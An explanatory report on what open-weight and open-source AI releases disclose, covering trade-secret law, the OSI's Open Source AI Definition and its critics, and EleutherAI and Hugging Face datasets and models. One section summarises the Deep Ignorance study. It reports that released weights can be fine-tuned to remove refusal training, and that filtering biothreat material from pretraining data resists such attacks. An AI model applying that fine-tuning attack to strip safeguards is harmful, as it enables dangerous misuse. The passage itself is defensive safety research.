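# Open-Weight and Open-Source AI Advocates on Disclosing Training Data and Methods

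## What a model release can disclose and what trade secrecy protects

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or "token". Its maker trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Some makers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others put them online for anyone to download, and usually call the model "open". Far fewer publish their training text or code, and people who work on open AI disagree about whether a model released without these should be called open. Some critics go further and say that a maker who releases the weights but withholds the rest still depends on trade secrets.

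Four organisations matter most to the dispute. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves software licences as open source, and in October 2024 it published a definition of Open Source AI that covers weights, code and information about training data. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, collected a public training dataset called the Pile and trained the GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia models (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026, *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*). Hugging Face runs the central repository where developers publish open models, and it led the project that trained BLOOM, an early open alternative to OpenAI's GPT models. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models under its own licence, which restricts their use.

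### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) splits a complete release into 17 components, most of which belong to one of five groups.

The first thing a release can disclose is its training data, which is also the part that makers most often withhold. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that had not been used to train OLMo 2, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They searched 8.3 tebibytes of Ai2's published data for any run of 40 or more words shared with their candidate documents, and discarded 156 candidates. An outsider could not run that search without the data, and a list of sources would not be enough. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a later Ai2 model, published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source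 text and the mix of about 6 trillion used to train the model. A mix can repeat some documents and omit others, so the pool alone doesn't show which documents the model was trained on or how often each was used.

Data-processing code turns the raw sources into the training mix by removing duplicates, filtering out pages and setting proportions. An outsider with the code and the raw sources can rebuild the dataset or see what the filters removed. With only the sources, they will end up with a different dataset and cannot tell whether a gap in the model's knowledge came from the sources or the filters.

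Training code and settings cover the network's design, the learning rate, the sequence of training stages and the random seed that fixes the order of the documents. Together with the data mixture and filtering, they make up the training recipe. Ai2 published OLMo 2's seed and its checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training. This let Banaei and colleagues restart a late stage of 50 billion tokens and feed the model the same text in the same order, except at 24,081 of about 12.2 million positions, where they substituted their own documents. Without these things, an outsider can observe the finished model but cannot change one part of its training and see the effect.

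With only a model's weights and the code to run them, a user can run the model on private hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Without the weights, a user has to go through the maker's service on the maker's terms or train the model again. Most people who could in principle rebuild a fully documented model will never do it. Training and evaluating the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, not counting the research that produced the recipe.

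Finally, a model's maker can release evaluation materials and documentation: test questions, scoring code, results, and reports such as the "data card", which summarises a dataset. Outsiders can rerun the maker's tests if they have the questions and the code, but otherwise they have to take the scores on trust. They also have to take a data card on trust if the data isn't released with it.

### Closed, open-weight and fully documented models

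A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is released without its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its maker may withhold other parts. The maker of a fully documented model, such as Olmo 3, publishes every group of parts above. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully documented model, with checkpoints from each major training stage, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols. Fully documented models can be competitive with others of similar size. In late 2025 the best Olmo 3 model scored 78.1 on a competition mathematics test, against 70.9 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B, and trailed it slightly on a broad knowledge test, 86.4 to 88.8.

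A model release's licence is separate from the components it discloses. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers (2026) approved a non-binding vocabulary that classifies releases by both. The lowest tier, "Weights Available AI", covers weights whose licence restricts use. "Open Weights AI" requires an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and either the full training data or, where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, a detailed description. The top tier is "Open Source AI with Open Data". In everyday speech, "open-weight" covers the two lowest tiers.

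A permissive licence covers only what the developer releases. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry an OSI-approved licence, and that this does not make them Open Source AI. Disclosing the data and code from a later stage of training also does not disclose those from an earlier stage. The developers of DR Tulu, a system for search and research, published their own training data and code, but they started with an open-weight model whose original data is not fully available. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) excludes DR Tulu from its category of fully open systems for that reason.

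### The four freedoms and the "preferred form"

The argument for disclosing more than weights comes from free software. The Open Source Initiative applies four freedoms to AI: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and produces its results, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. It says all four require access to the "preferred form" for making modifications.

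In software, a programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file that a machine can run but a person can barely read. People can patch a binary, but nobody who has the source would choose to. A licence to modify the software is therefore of little use to someone who has only the binary.

Trained models have no obvious counterpart to source code. A contributor to an OSI forum thread, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, compared the weights to a compiled binary, and the data and code to its source. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) emphasized the data, which he regards as the source code of a neural network.

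Open weights are like a compiled program for some changes but not for others. Ai2 has all of Olmo 3's data and code, yet it made the conversational and reasoning versions by further training the base model's weights. Recompiling a program often takes minutes, while the main training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 47 days. So even the maker prefers to start from the weights when adding a new speciality or changing the tone. But someone who wants a model trained without certain documents, or with a different data filter, needs the data and the recipe. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) concludes that open weights limit the freedom to modify and prevent full study. The claim about study looks more secure, because how much the freedom to modify suffers depends on what the user wants to change.

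### The legal test for a trade secret

In Europe the test comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 2(1) sets three requirements, and information must meet all of them:

- It is not generally known among, or readily accessible to, people who normally deal with that kind of information.
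- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The American test, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), is similar. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must derive independent economic value from being neither generally known nor "readily ascertainable through proper means". The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 changed whose knowledge counts, from that of "the public" to that of another person who could profit from the information. So a technique that every rival laboratory knows is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

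The directive and the American statute can both protect an arrangement of public information. The directive covers information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and the statute lists "compilations", so a dataset made entirely of public web pages could qualify. The holder must also have taken steps to guard the information, beyond staying silent about it. Neither law gives the holder a monopoly, so rivals may discover the same thing independently. They may also take a product apart to learn from it, although recital 16 of the directive lets the parties to a contract agree otherwise. Article 1(2)(b) of the directive leaves intact any law that requires disclosure in the public interest, which matters for the summary of training content that the EU AI Act requires.

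Publication ends secrecy, for practical purposes permanently, but only for what the holder has published and what others can readily work out from it. For example, a company can sell a drink without publishing the formula, but customers are free to analyse the drink.

### A release of weights alone

Suppose a firm publishes a model's weights, the code to run them and a report of the model's test scores, but withholds the training data, the data-processing code and the training code.

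| Part | What the firm did | Can it still be a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code to run them | Published | No, though licence terms may still limit their use |
| Individual training documents | Withheld | No, where they are public web pages or books on sale |
| Selection and proportions of the data | Withheld | Yes, if secrecy gives them value and the firm guards them |
| Data-processing code, training code, settings | Withheld | Yes, on the same conditions, minus any method already common knowledge in the field |
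| Test scores | Published | No |
| Internal tests | Withheld | Yes, on the same conditions |

A withheld part of a release is a trade secret only if the firm can show that it took real precautions, such as restricted access and confidentiality agreements, and that the information has commercial value. Value is easy to show for a data mixture that would save a competitor months of experiments. It is harder to show for a list of pirated books, which would interest the books' authors more than any competitor. Recital 14 of the directive counts harm to a holder's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value, which helps the firm, but it also refers to a legitimate interest in confidentiality, which may not help.

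Firms have reasons besides trade secrecy to withhold training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions privacy alongside competitive advantage, and copyright may forbid a firm to redistribute the books it trained on. Copyright explains why a firm does not publish the texts, but not why it withholds their titles.

Releasing the weights also lets outsiders test them for traces of the training data. These tests mostly don't work well, so the firm can still conceal much about the data by withholding it.

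An author who wants to know whether a firm trained its model on her novel can try to make the model recite it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried this with 200 books and 14 models. They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted anything above 0.1% as extraction. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to produce nearly the whole book. But most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even though the books came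 from a collection that several model makers are known to have used. A model's failure to recite a novel therefore proves almost nothing about whether the novel was in its training data, although a recitation is very good evidence that it was.

Subtler tests look for text that the model predicts slightly too well. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues is the cleanest check on these tests, because a coin flip decided which document in each of 7,814 matched pairs went into training. They measured how often a test ranked a document from the training data above one that was left out, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For documents that appeared once in training, tests that used only the model scored within 7 percentage points of guessing.

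A near-perfect comparison model, identical except for the inserted documents, raised the figure to 77%. Even then, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents that were not in the training data, the basic test caught only 3.8% of those that were. Collections of documents were much easier to detect. With that comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the set was in the training data, and 14 were enough with a model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order.

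The author who has only the released weights can use little of this. To train a comparison model, she would need the firm's recipe and data. She would also need similar texts that she knows the firm did not use, and she cannot confirm that without searching the data. Poorly chosen comparison texts can make the test badly wrong. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 physics-and-mathematics-style preprints that the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, their test wrongly flagged the preprints as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. These results come from one small model and one stage of training. Repetition makes detection easier, and papers that the model had seen four to eight times were mostly detectable, again with the near-perfect comparison model.

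Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and if the questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Ettinger and colleagues point to a strange result in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In some experiments on open-weight models, spurious rewards improved scores as much as real ones did. Contamination, meaning test material in the earlier training data, could explain this, but outsiders could not check because the models' makers had not disclosed the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues checked their reinforcement-learning problems against the earlier training data and removed the overlaps. They published the data and the code for removing test material, so others can repeat the check.

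## What the Open Source AI Definition requires about training data

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, the maker of an Open Source AI must release three things: data information, code and parameters. It does not have to release the training data. It has to describe the data well enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", and the description must include:

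- a complete account of all the training data, including any the maker cannot share, covering where it came from, what it contains, how the maker obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered;
- a list of all the publicly available training data, with places to get it;
- a list of all the training data that third parties supply, with places to get it, even if they charge.

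The definition lets a maker withhold some of the training data, but not the code or the parameters. The maker must publish all the source code for training and running the system, including the settings, and this code must fully specify how the maker filtered the data and carried out the training. The maker must also release the parameters, including the weights, on terms that the OSI approves. The same requirements apply to a maker who releases "Open Source weights" instead of a whole system.

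How much of the data depends on its legal status. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divide training data into four classes:

| Class | What it covers | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online | Give full details of where to find it |
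| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Give full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the maker cannot share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

The OSI's example for the last class is a hospital, which should learn enough from the description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

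The FAQ counts "all legally shareable data" among the things needed to modify a system. The definition requires two lists and a description, but doesn't explicitly require a maker to publish a dataset. This difference hardly matters for public web pages, because a list of addresses is enough. But suppose a company paid experts to write 100,000 worked solutions and owns all the rights. Neither list covers these solutions, because nobody else supplies them. The FAQ suggests that the company must share them, while under the definition's wording a complete description might be enough.

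The wording became stricter during drafting. In draft 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked for enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". It gave only examples of what the description might contain, and it listed the training datasets as an optional component. By the first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, the OSI had removed the phrase about similar data, made the contents of the description compulsory and added the two lists. The candidate still asked for a "detailed" description, which version 1.0 changed to a "complete" one. The OSI's fullest defence of the idea dates from draft 0.0.8, so it defends a looser text than the one in force.

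### The case against requiring the datasets

That defence, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, argues mostly from examples. The Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train Pythia, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, which was in litigation in the United States when the post appeared. Sharing the Pile seems to be legal in Japan, and its legal status in the European Union is unclear. The post asks whether Pythia would be Open Source AI only in Japan if the definition required the dataset. It also asks whether Pythia would have lost the label when the Pile went offline, and what that would have meant for applications other people had built on it.

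Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's OLMo models, moved from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. The OSI thinks the change settled little, because Dolma appears to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, although nobody had sued Ai2 at that point. The last example is federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices or servers. Federated learning never produces a central dataset, so a rule requiring one would exclude every model trained this way.

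The OSI also argues that a developer who publishes a dataset takes on a legal risk that a secretive competitor avoids. It suspects that OpenAI, Anthropic and other closed developers trained on much the same questionable material, but this is far harder to prove against a firm that publishes nothing. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that European copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing anyone to redistribute them, and that patients may agree to the use of their records in training but not to publication.

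These are good reasons not to make redistribution compulsory, but under version 1.0 they don't justify hiding the sources. A developer who trained on pirated books would still have to disclose where the books came from. The worry about retraction is also less specific to AI than the OSI implies. A court can order a software project to stop distributing copied code, and nobody concludes from this that a program can be open source without its source code. Federated learning is a difficulty for some medical systems, but it matters little for large language models, whose developers normally gather their text in one place.

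Critics of draft 0.0.8 proposed that developers replace data they cannot share with synthetic (computer-generated) data. The OSI answered that this is expensive and untested at scale. It told critics who wanted every component to be open that even the GNU project, which began the free software movement, had made exceptions for proprietary system libraries when this helped produce more free software.

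### The Reddit example

A participant in the OSI's forum asked about a system trained on posts licensed directly from Reddit. Suppose the developer paid for the posts but has no right to share them. It publishes its code and describes what it bought, how it chose the posts and which ones its filters removed. A second developer then takes Reddit posts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trains a new system with the same code. If the published information is enough to make the second system substantially equivalent to the first, the OSI would count the first as Open Source AI.

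The two systems need to be equivalent, but their datasets may differ. The second developer will have some posts the first did not and lack others, so the weights will differ too. This suits someone who wants a working system to build on, but is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the first system learned from a particular post or had test questions in its training data.

The example also depends on a good substitute being available. If the purchased posts had never been on the public web, even a perfect description would not help the second developer replace them. Version 1.0 partly covers this case, because a developer must now list data that third parties supply for a fee. Anyone with enough money could then buy the posts from Reddit, if Reddit was willing to sell. The OSI has not said how close the two systems must be, for example by setting a permitted gap in test scores.

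### Which models passed

Volunteers tested the draft definition on existing models. The OSI reported the results in its defence of draft 0.0.8 and, for a longer list of models, in the later FAQ.

| Models | Result for draft 0.0.8 | Result in the later FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2) | Pass | Pass |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) | Not mentioned | Pass |
| BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder (BigCode) | Fail: restrictions on use | Would probably pass with different terms |
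| Falcon (TII) | Fail: no data information | Would probably pass with different terms |
| Llama (Meta), Grok (X), Mistral's models | Fail: no data information | Fail: missing components, unsuitable terms or both |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Not mentioned | Fail, on the same grounds |

BLOOM and StarCoder failed because their licences forbid certain uses, and the definition does not allow such restrictions. Their makers had published enough about the data. Llama, Grok and Mistral failed because of the data, and the OSI said they would have failed even under a fully open licence. Falcon is grouped with Llama, Grok and Mistral in the earlier account and with BLOOM and StarCoder in the later one. The OSI does not explain the change, so Falcon is poor evidence for either kind of failure.

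Pythia stayed on the OSI's list of passing models after its training dataset, the Pile, had gone offline, which shows that the data information requirement does not depend on the dataset staying online. EleutherAI endorsed the definition. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, said in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* that the definition supports the needs of independent researchers. At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed it by December 2024, according to Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

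Meta rejected the definition in October 2024. To comply, it would have needed to publish information about Llama's training data, release the training code and change Llama's licence. The OSI could not force Meta to do this, or to stop calling Llama open source, because the OSI never secured a trademark on the phrase.

### Critics who want the data itself

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which maintains the original definition of free software, announced a preliminary position on 22 October 2024, days before version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition came out. The FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) reported that a working group was drawing up criteria for free machine learning applications. In a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), the FSF says it will not call an application "free" unless all its training data and processing scripts respect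 the four freedoms.

The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to keep patients' records private. It says that using a system trained on those records may be "ethically excusable" if the system does a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Both organisations would therefore accept a hospital's use of such a system, but the FSF would still call it nonfree, while the OSI could call it open source.

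The OSI usually replies to such critics that training data is not source code. People write source code and can reliably rebuild a program from it, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training that even its makers struggle to repeat. This is a fair answer to Schneier, who equates the two, and to Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and would apply it to training data unchanged, but it is a weak one to the FSF. In slides for a 2025 conference talk on the FSF's criteria, Kooyman agreed that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code. He still concluded that the data should be free, because users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. The FSF still held this position in April 2026, when its licensing manager listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation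 Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported.

Schneier also complained that the definition permits secret training "mechanisms", but this seems to conflict with its requirement for the complete training code. His complaint about secret data is better founded.

Debian's dissent is awkward for the OSI, which based its 1998 definition of open source software largely on Debian's guidelines. Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, had for years used the name "ToxicCandy" for models with an open licence but hidden training data. In Debian's *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), another contributor supported Zhou and wrote that adopting the OSI's approach would substantially weaken Debian's guidelines. Zhou then proposed Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), which would have kept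 models out of the main software archive if their makers had not released the original training data or program. Eight developers seconded it. An appendix to the proposal acknowledged that some models Debian would exclude might satisfy the OSI's definition.

Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025 and explained on Debian's mailing list that the community was not ready to vote. Opponents had not had time to draft alternatives, and a vote on one option would have convinced few people. The episode shows that a group of Debian developers want the data, but not that Debian as a whole does.

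Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected to the definition's timing as much as its text. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argued that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without stronger rules on the disclosure and licensing of training sets. He blamed the weak rules on the OSI's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which he thought favoured companies with systems to sell. He wanted the OSI to repeal the definition and reissue it as recommendations. He expected this to become harder with time, because the OSI could hardly take the label away from systems that had relied on it. He was unsure what the definition should require. He called freely licensed public data the ideal, allowed that some compromise might be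 acceptable, and guessed that a reasonable answer would take at least a decade.

The OSI answers the demand for reproducibility by saying that open source software has never had to be reproducible either. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program, and the Open Source Definition makes this possible without requiring it. The comparison holds for a model trained on public data, but not for one trained on data that can't be shared, because outsiders have no way to attempt the same build. The OSI also argues that a definition that admitted only open data would confine Open Source AI to a tiny niche. OpenForum Europe took a similar view in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, saying that training data brings legal and technical problems that are almost always outside a developer's control.

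### Whether unshareable data lets secrecy back in

The Open Source AI Definition allows some secrecy, though much less than an ordinary open-weight release does. A firm that complies must disclose its filters, code and settings, which are the parts of its training method that competitors could most easily copy. It can withhold the contents of a dataset that can't be shared, and those contents could still qualify as a trade secret.

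Version 1.0 does not define "unshareable", so a company could withhold a valuable dataset and explain that it wants to keep the data from competitors. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) evidently means something narrower, since its 2025 report allows a description in place of the data only "when distribution isn't possible". The G7 vocabulary of May 2026, which the OSI helped to draft over three months, explicitly excuses a company from releasing data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. The OSI describes this as a restriction on the exceptions in its own definition. A company can still make sharing legally impossible by signing a contract that forbids it. If the contract also gives the company exclusive use, no competitor can buy the same data.

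No one is responsible for checking whether an AI system meets the definition. The OSI reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems, and it says that the volunteers' results are not certifications. It describes a "skilled person" as anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task. Patent law has a similar test, but an examiner or a court applies it.

The most direct way to apply the test would be to have a competent team retrain the system from the published information. For the largest Olmo 3 model that would cost millions of dollars, and if the result were disappointing, it would be hard to tell whether the description was inadequate, the team made mistakes, or their substitute data was worse. More cheaply, an outsider can follow the links in the data lists, run the processing code on the public part of the data, and train a small model with the published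 settings. These checks would expose missing code and dead links. They would probably not expose a maker who left an embarrassing source off the list, because tests on the weights alone seldom reveal whether a given document was in the training data, so the definition relies on makers to list their sources honestly.

### A single threshold or several tiers

Some critics object to having a single threshold. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) called the definition a "take it or leave it" approach and pointed to the Model Openness Framework, which grades releases in three tiers. In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, defended the single threshold. He said that Linux and BSD, two free operating systems, have very different licences but both count as open source because they meet the same minimum requirements.

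A year later the OSI helped the G7 write that openness in AI "is a spectrum". The two positions are compatible if Open Source AI is one point on a scale, which is roughly how the G7 tiers treat it. A scale gives credit for partial disclosure, whereas under a single threshold a firm that publishes nearly everything gets the same result as one that publishes only weights. A threshold is more useful to a legislator, who has to decide which developers receive an exemption.

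*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, questions whether the top tier of the G7's scale matters in practice. RedMonk applied the tiers to 68 prominent models in 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 had weights under an open-source licence, 20 had weights under a restricted licence, and none qualified as Open Source AI. OLMo and Pythia would have ranked higher, but RedMonk left them out because it did not consider them competitive with the models it included.

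IBM and DeepSeek come close to meeting the definition. IBM documents its training in detail but doesn't publish the code, and DeepSeek has released some training code but not the full pipeline. The OSI let developers withhold data they can't share so that Open Source AI would not be a niche. Two years later it is a niche among leading models, and a requirement to publish datasets can't be the cause because the definition has none. RedMonk concludes that "open weights" will become the usual term, and suggests that a strict definition that few models meet might not have been a bad thing.

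The OSI has begun consulting on changes. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a conference programme entry, describes a session that would give an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for a new version. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) are small meetings where people from industry, government, universities and civil society discuss the definition's future under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The OSI scheduled the first for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, North Carolina, and the second for six days later in Barcelona. Version 1.0 was still the current text on 10 November, when the OSI published its post about the first meeting.

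## How EleutherAI and Hugging Face publish data and training methods

The Open Source AI Definition lets developers describe training data they can't share instead of releasing it. EleutherAI and Hugging Face have often published the training text itself, along with the code that prepared it. Their releases allow experiments that nobody could run on an ordinary open-weight model, but they also create legal risk and a lot of extra work.

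### The Pile and Pythia

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, a dataset it was using to train its own models. It held about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and computer code. According to EleutherAI's 2025 blog post *The Common Pile v0.1*, no model developer had ever released a dataset close to that size for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI released in early 2021, was the first large language model whose creators had also published its training data.

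One of the Pile's 22 sources was Books3, a collection of pirated books. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports that the Pile had become a standard resource for other developers by the time it was taken offline under pressure from rightsholders.

In 2023 EleutherAI used the Pile to train Pythia, a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. It trained every model on the same documents in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints for each one along with tools for reconstructing that order. Researchers can look up when a passage appeared in training, then compare the checkpoints before and after to see whether a model memorised it at once or only after several repetitions. With only the final weights, they could measure what the model had memorised but not when. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says in her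 talk *Building Public Data for LLMs* that Pythia set the standard of openness that Ai2 and others later adopted.

### The Common Pile

In June 2025 EleutherAI, with Hugging Face, Ai2 and about a dozen other institutions, released a successor to the Pile. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to train a competitive model using only public-domain or openly licensed text. They counted a licence as open if it lets anyone use, modify and share the work for any purpose, which excluded the common "non-commercial" licences.

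Checking the licences took much of the effort. Website owners write things like "MIT-ish license", or combine a Creative Commons licence with "all rights reserved". People also upload other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call license laundering. Biderman found whole anime episodes on YouTube under a Creative Commons licence. Automated tools were unreliable, partly because many sites show their licence as an image, so people did much of the checking:

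- For web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers. They then inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept 537.
- For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos.
- They dropped some sources entirely, including a Hacker News dataset, because they could not be confident that the licence came from the copyright holder.

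Biderman says the results became smaller but much more reliable once reviewers began looking for a reason to reject each document instead of asking whether they could use it. Some errors probably remain. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright.

The raw collection came to 7,558 gigabytes from 30 sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut it to 1,838 gigabytes, and most of the removed data was code. At the team's figure of about four bytes per token, that leaves roughly 460 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion.

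Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To reach those totals, they had to repeat text, up to about six times in the shorter run and 16 times in the longer one. They compared Comma with models of the same size that other developers had trained on a similar number of tokens of unlicensed text.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) |
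|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
| Comma (shorter run) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Comma (longer run) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

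The averages slightly overstate Comma's performance relative to its rivals because they include two coding tests. Without those tests, the shorter training run scores about a point below four of its five rivals. Comma's weakness on questions about everyday situations is probably due to the shortage of openly licensed personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. Still, Comma roughly matches models from 2023 and early 2024 whose developers had far more text to choose from.

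Despite these results, there isn't enough openly licensed text to support a leading model. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing, but a developer who wants tens of trillions of tokens still has to use text without a clear licence. Biderman also worries that models trained on public-domain books, which are mostly about a century old, may learn the prejudices of that time. She says there is almost no research on this.

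### An experiment that needed control of the data

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes an open-weight model safer. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, typically within a few hundred steps. A model that never learned the dangerous material should be harder to fine-tune for harmful use.

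The team trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and the same design as a Pythia model. The team trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version passed flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored some of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

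The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats that required them to judge each answer separately, they scored no better than chance. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

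Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried survived fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Their questions also tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

The experiment gives the public a reason to ask how other developers filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material, but none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A developer could publish those details without publishing the data.

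### Hugging Face's data and recipes

Hugging Face released FineWeb, a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens of web text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, in 2024. Hugging Face also published the processing code and the small models it had trained to choose between filters. A smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps the pages that a classifier rated as educational.

FineWeb is better training material than the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7, compared with 40.8 for the filtered Common Pile and 39.6 for the original Pile. EleutherAI attributes the gap to FineWeb's larger pool of text, which allows stricter filtering.

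But Hugging Face's licence for FineWeb covers only the collection, and the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it. A published dataset can therefore be fully open to inspection and still contain text that its publisher has no clear right to distribute. For this reason, Biderman classes FineWeb-Edu as proprietary data, along with the Pile and Ai2's Dolma. She says that if you ask someone in AI to name three pretraining datasets, all three will probably be proprietary.

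In July 2025, Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on about 11 trillion tokens. It published the weights, the mixture of public datasets for each stage of training, the training settings and the intermediate checkpoints. Together these form a nearly complete training recipe that another developer with enough chips could follow.

The *Smol Training Playbook*, which Hugging Face published that October, adds the reasoning behind the recipe and the mistakes the team made. About 1 trillion tokens into the main run, the team noticed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than a smaller predecessor. They traced the problem to a bug that gave the same random seed to chips that should have had different ones, and restarted the run. Companies rarely publish such details, which could well have the commercial value required of a trade secret.

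Others still use these releases. In 2026, the company Gensyn used FineWeb-Edu for about 13% of the training mix of OPEN-1B, the model discussed below.

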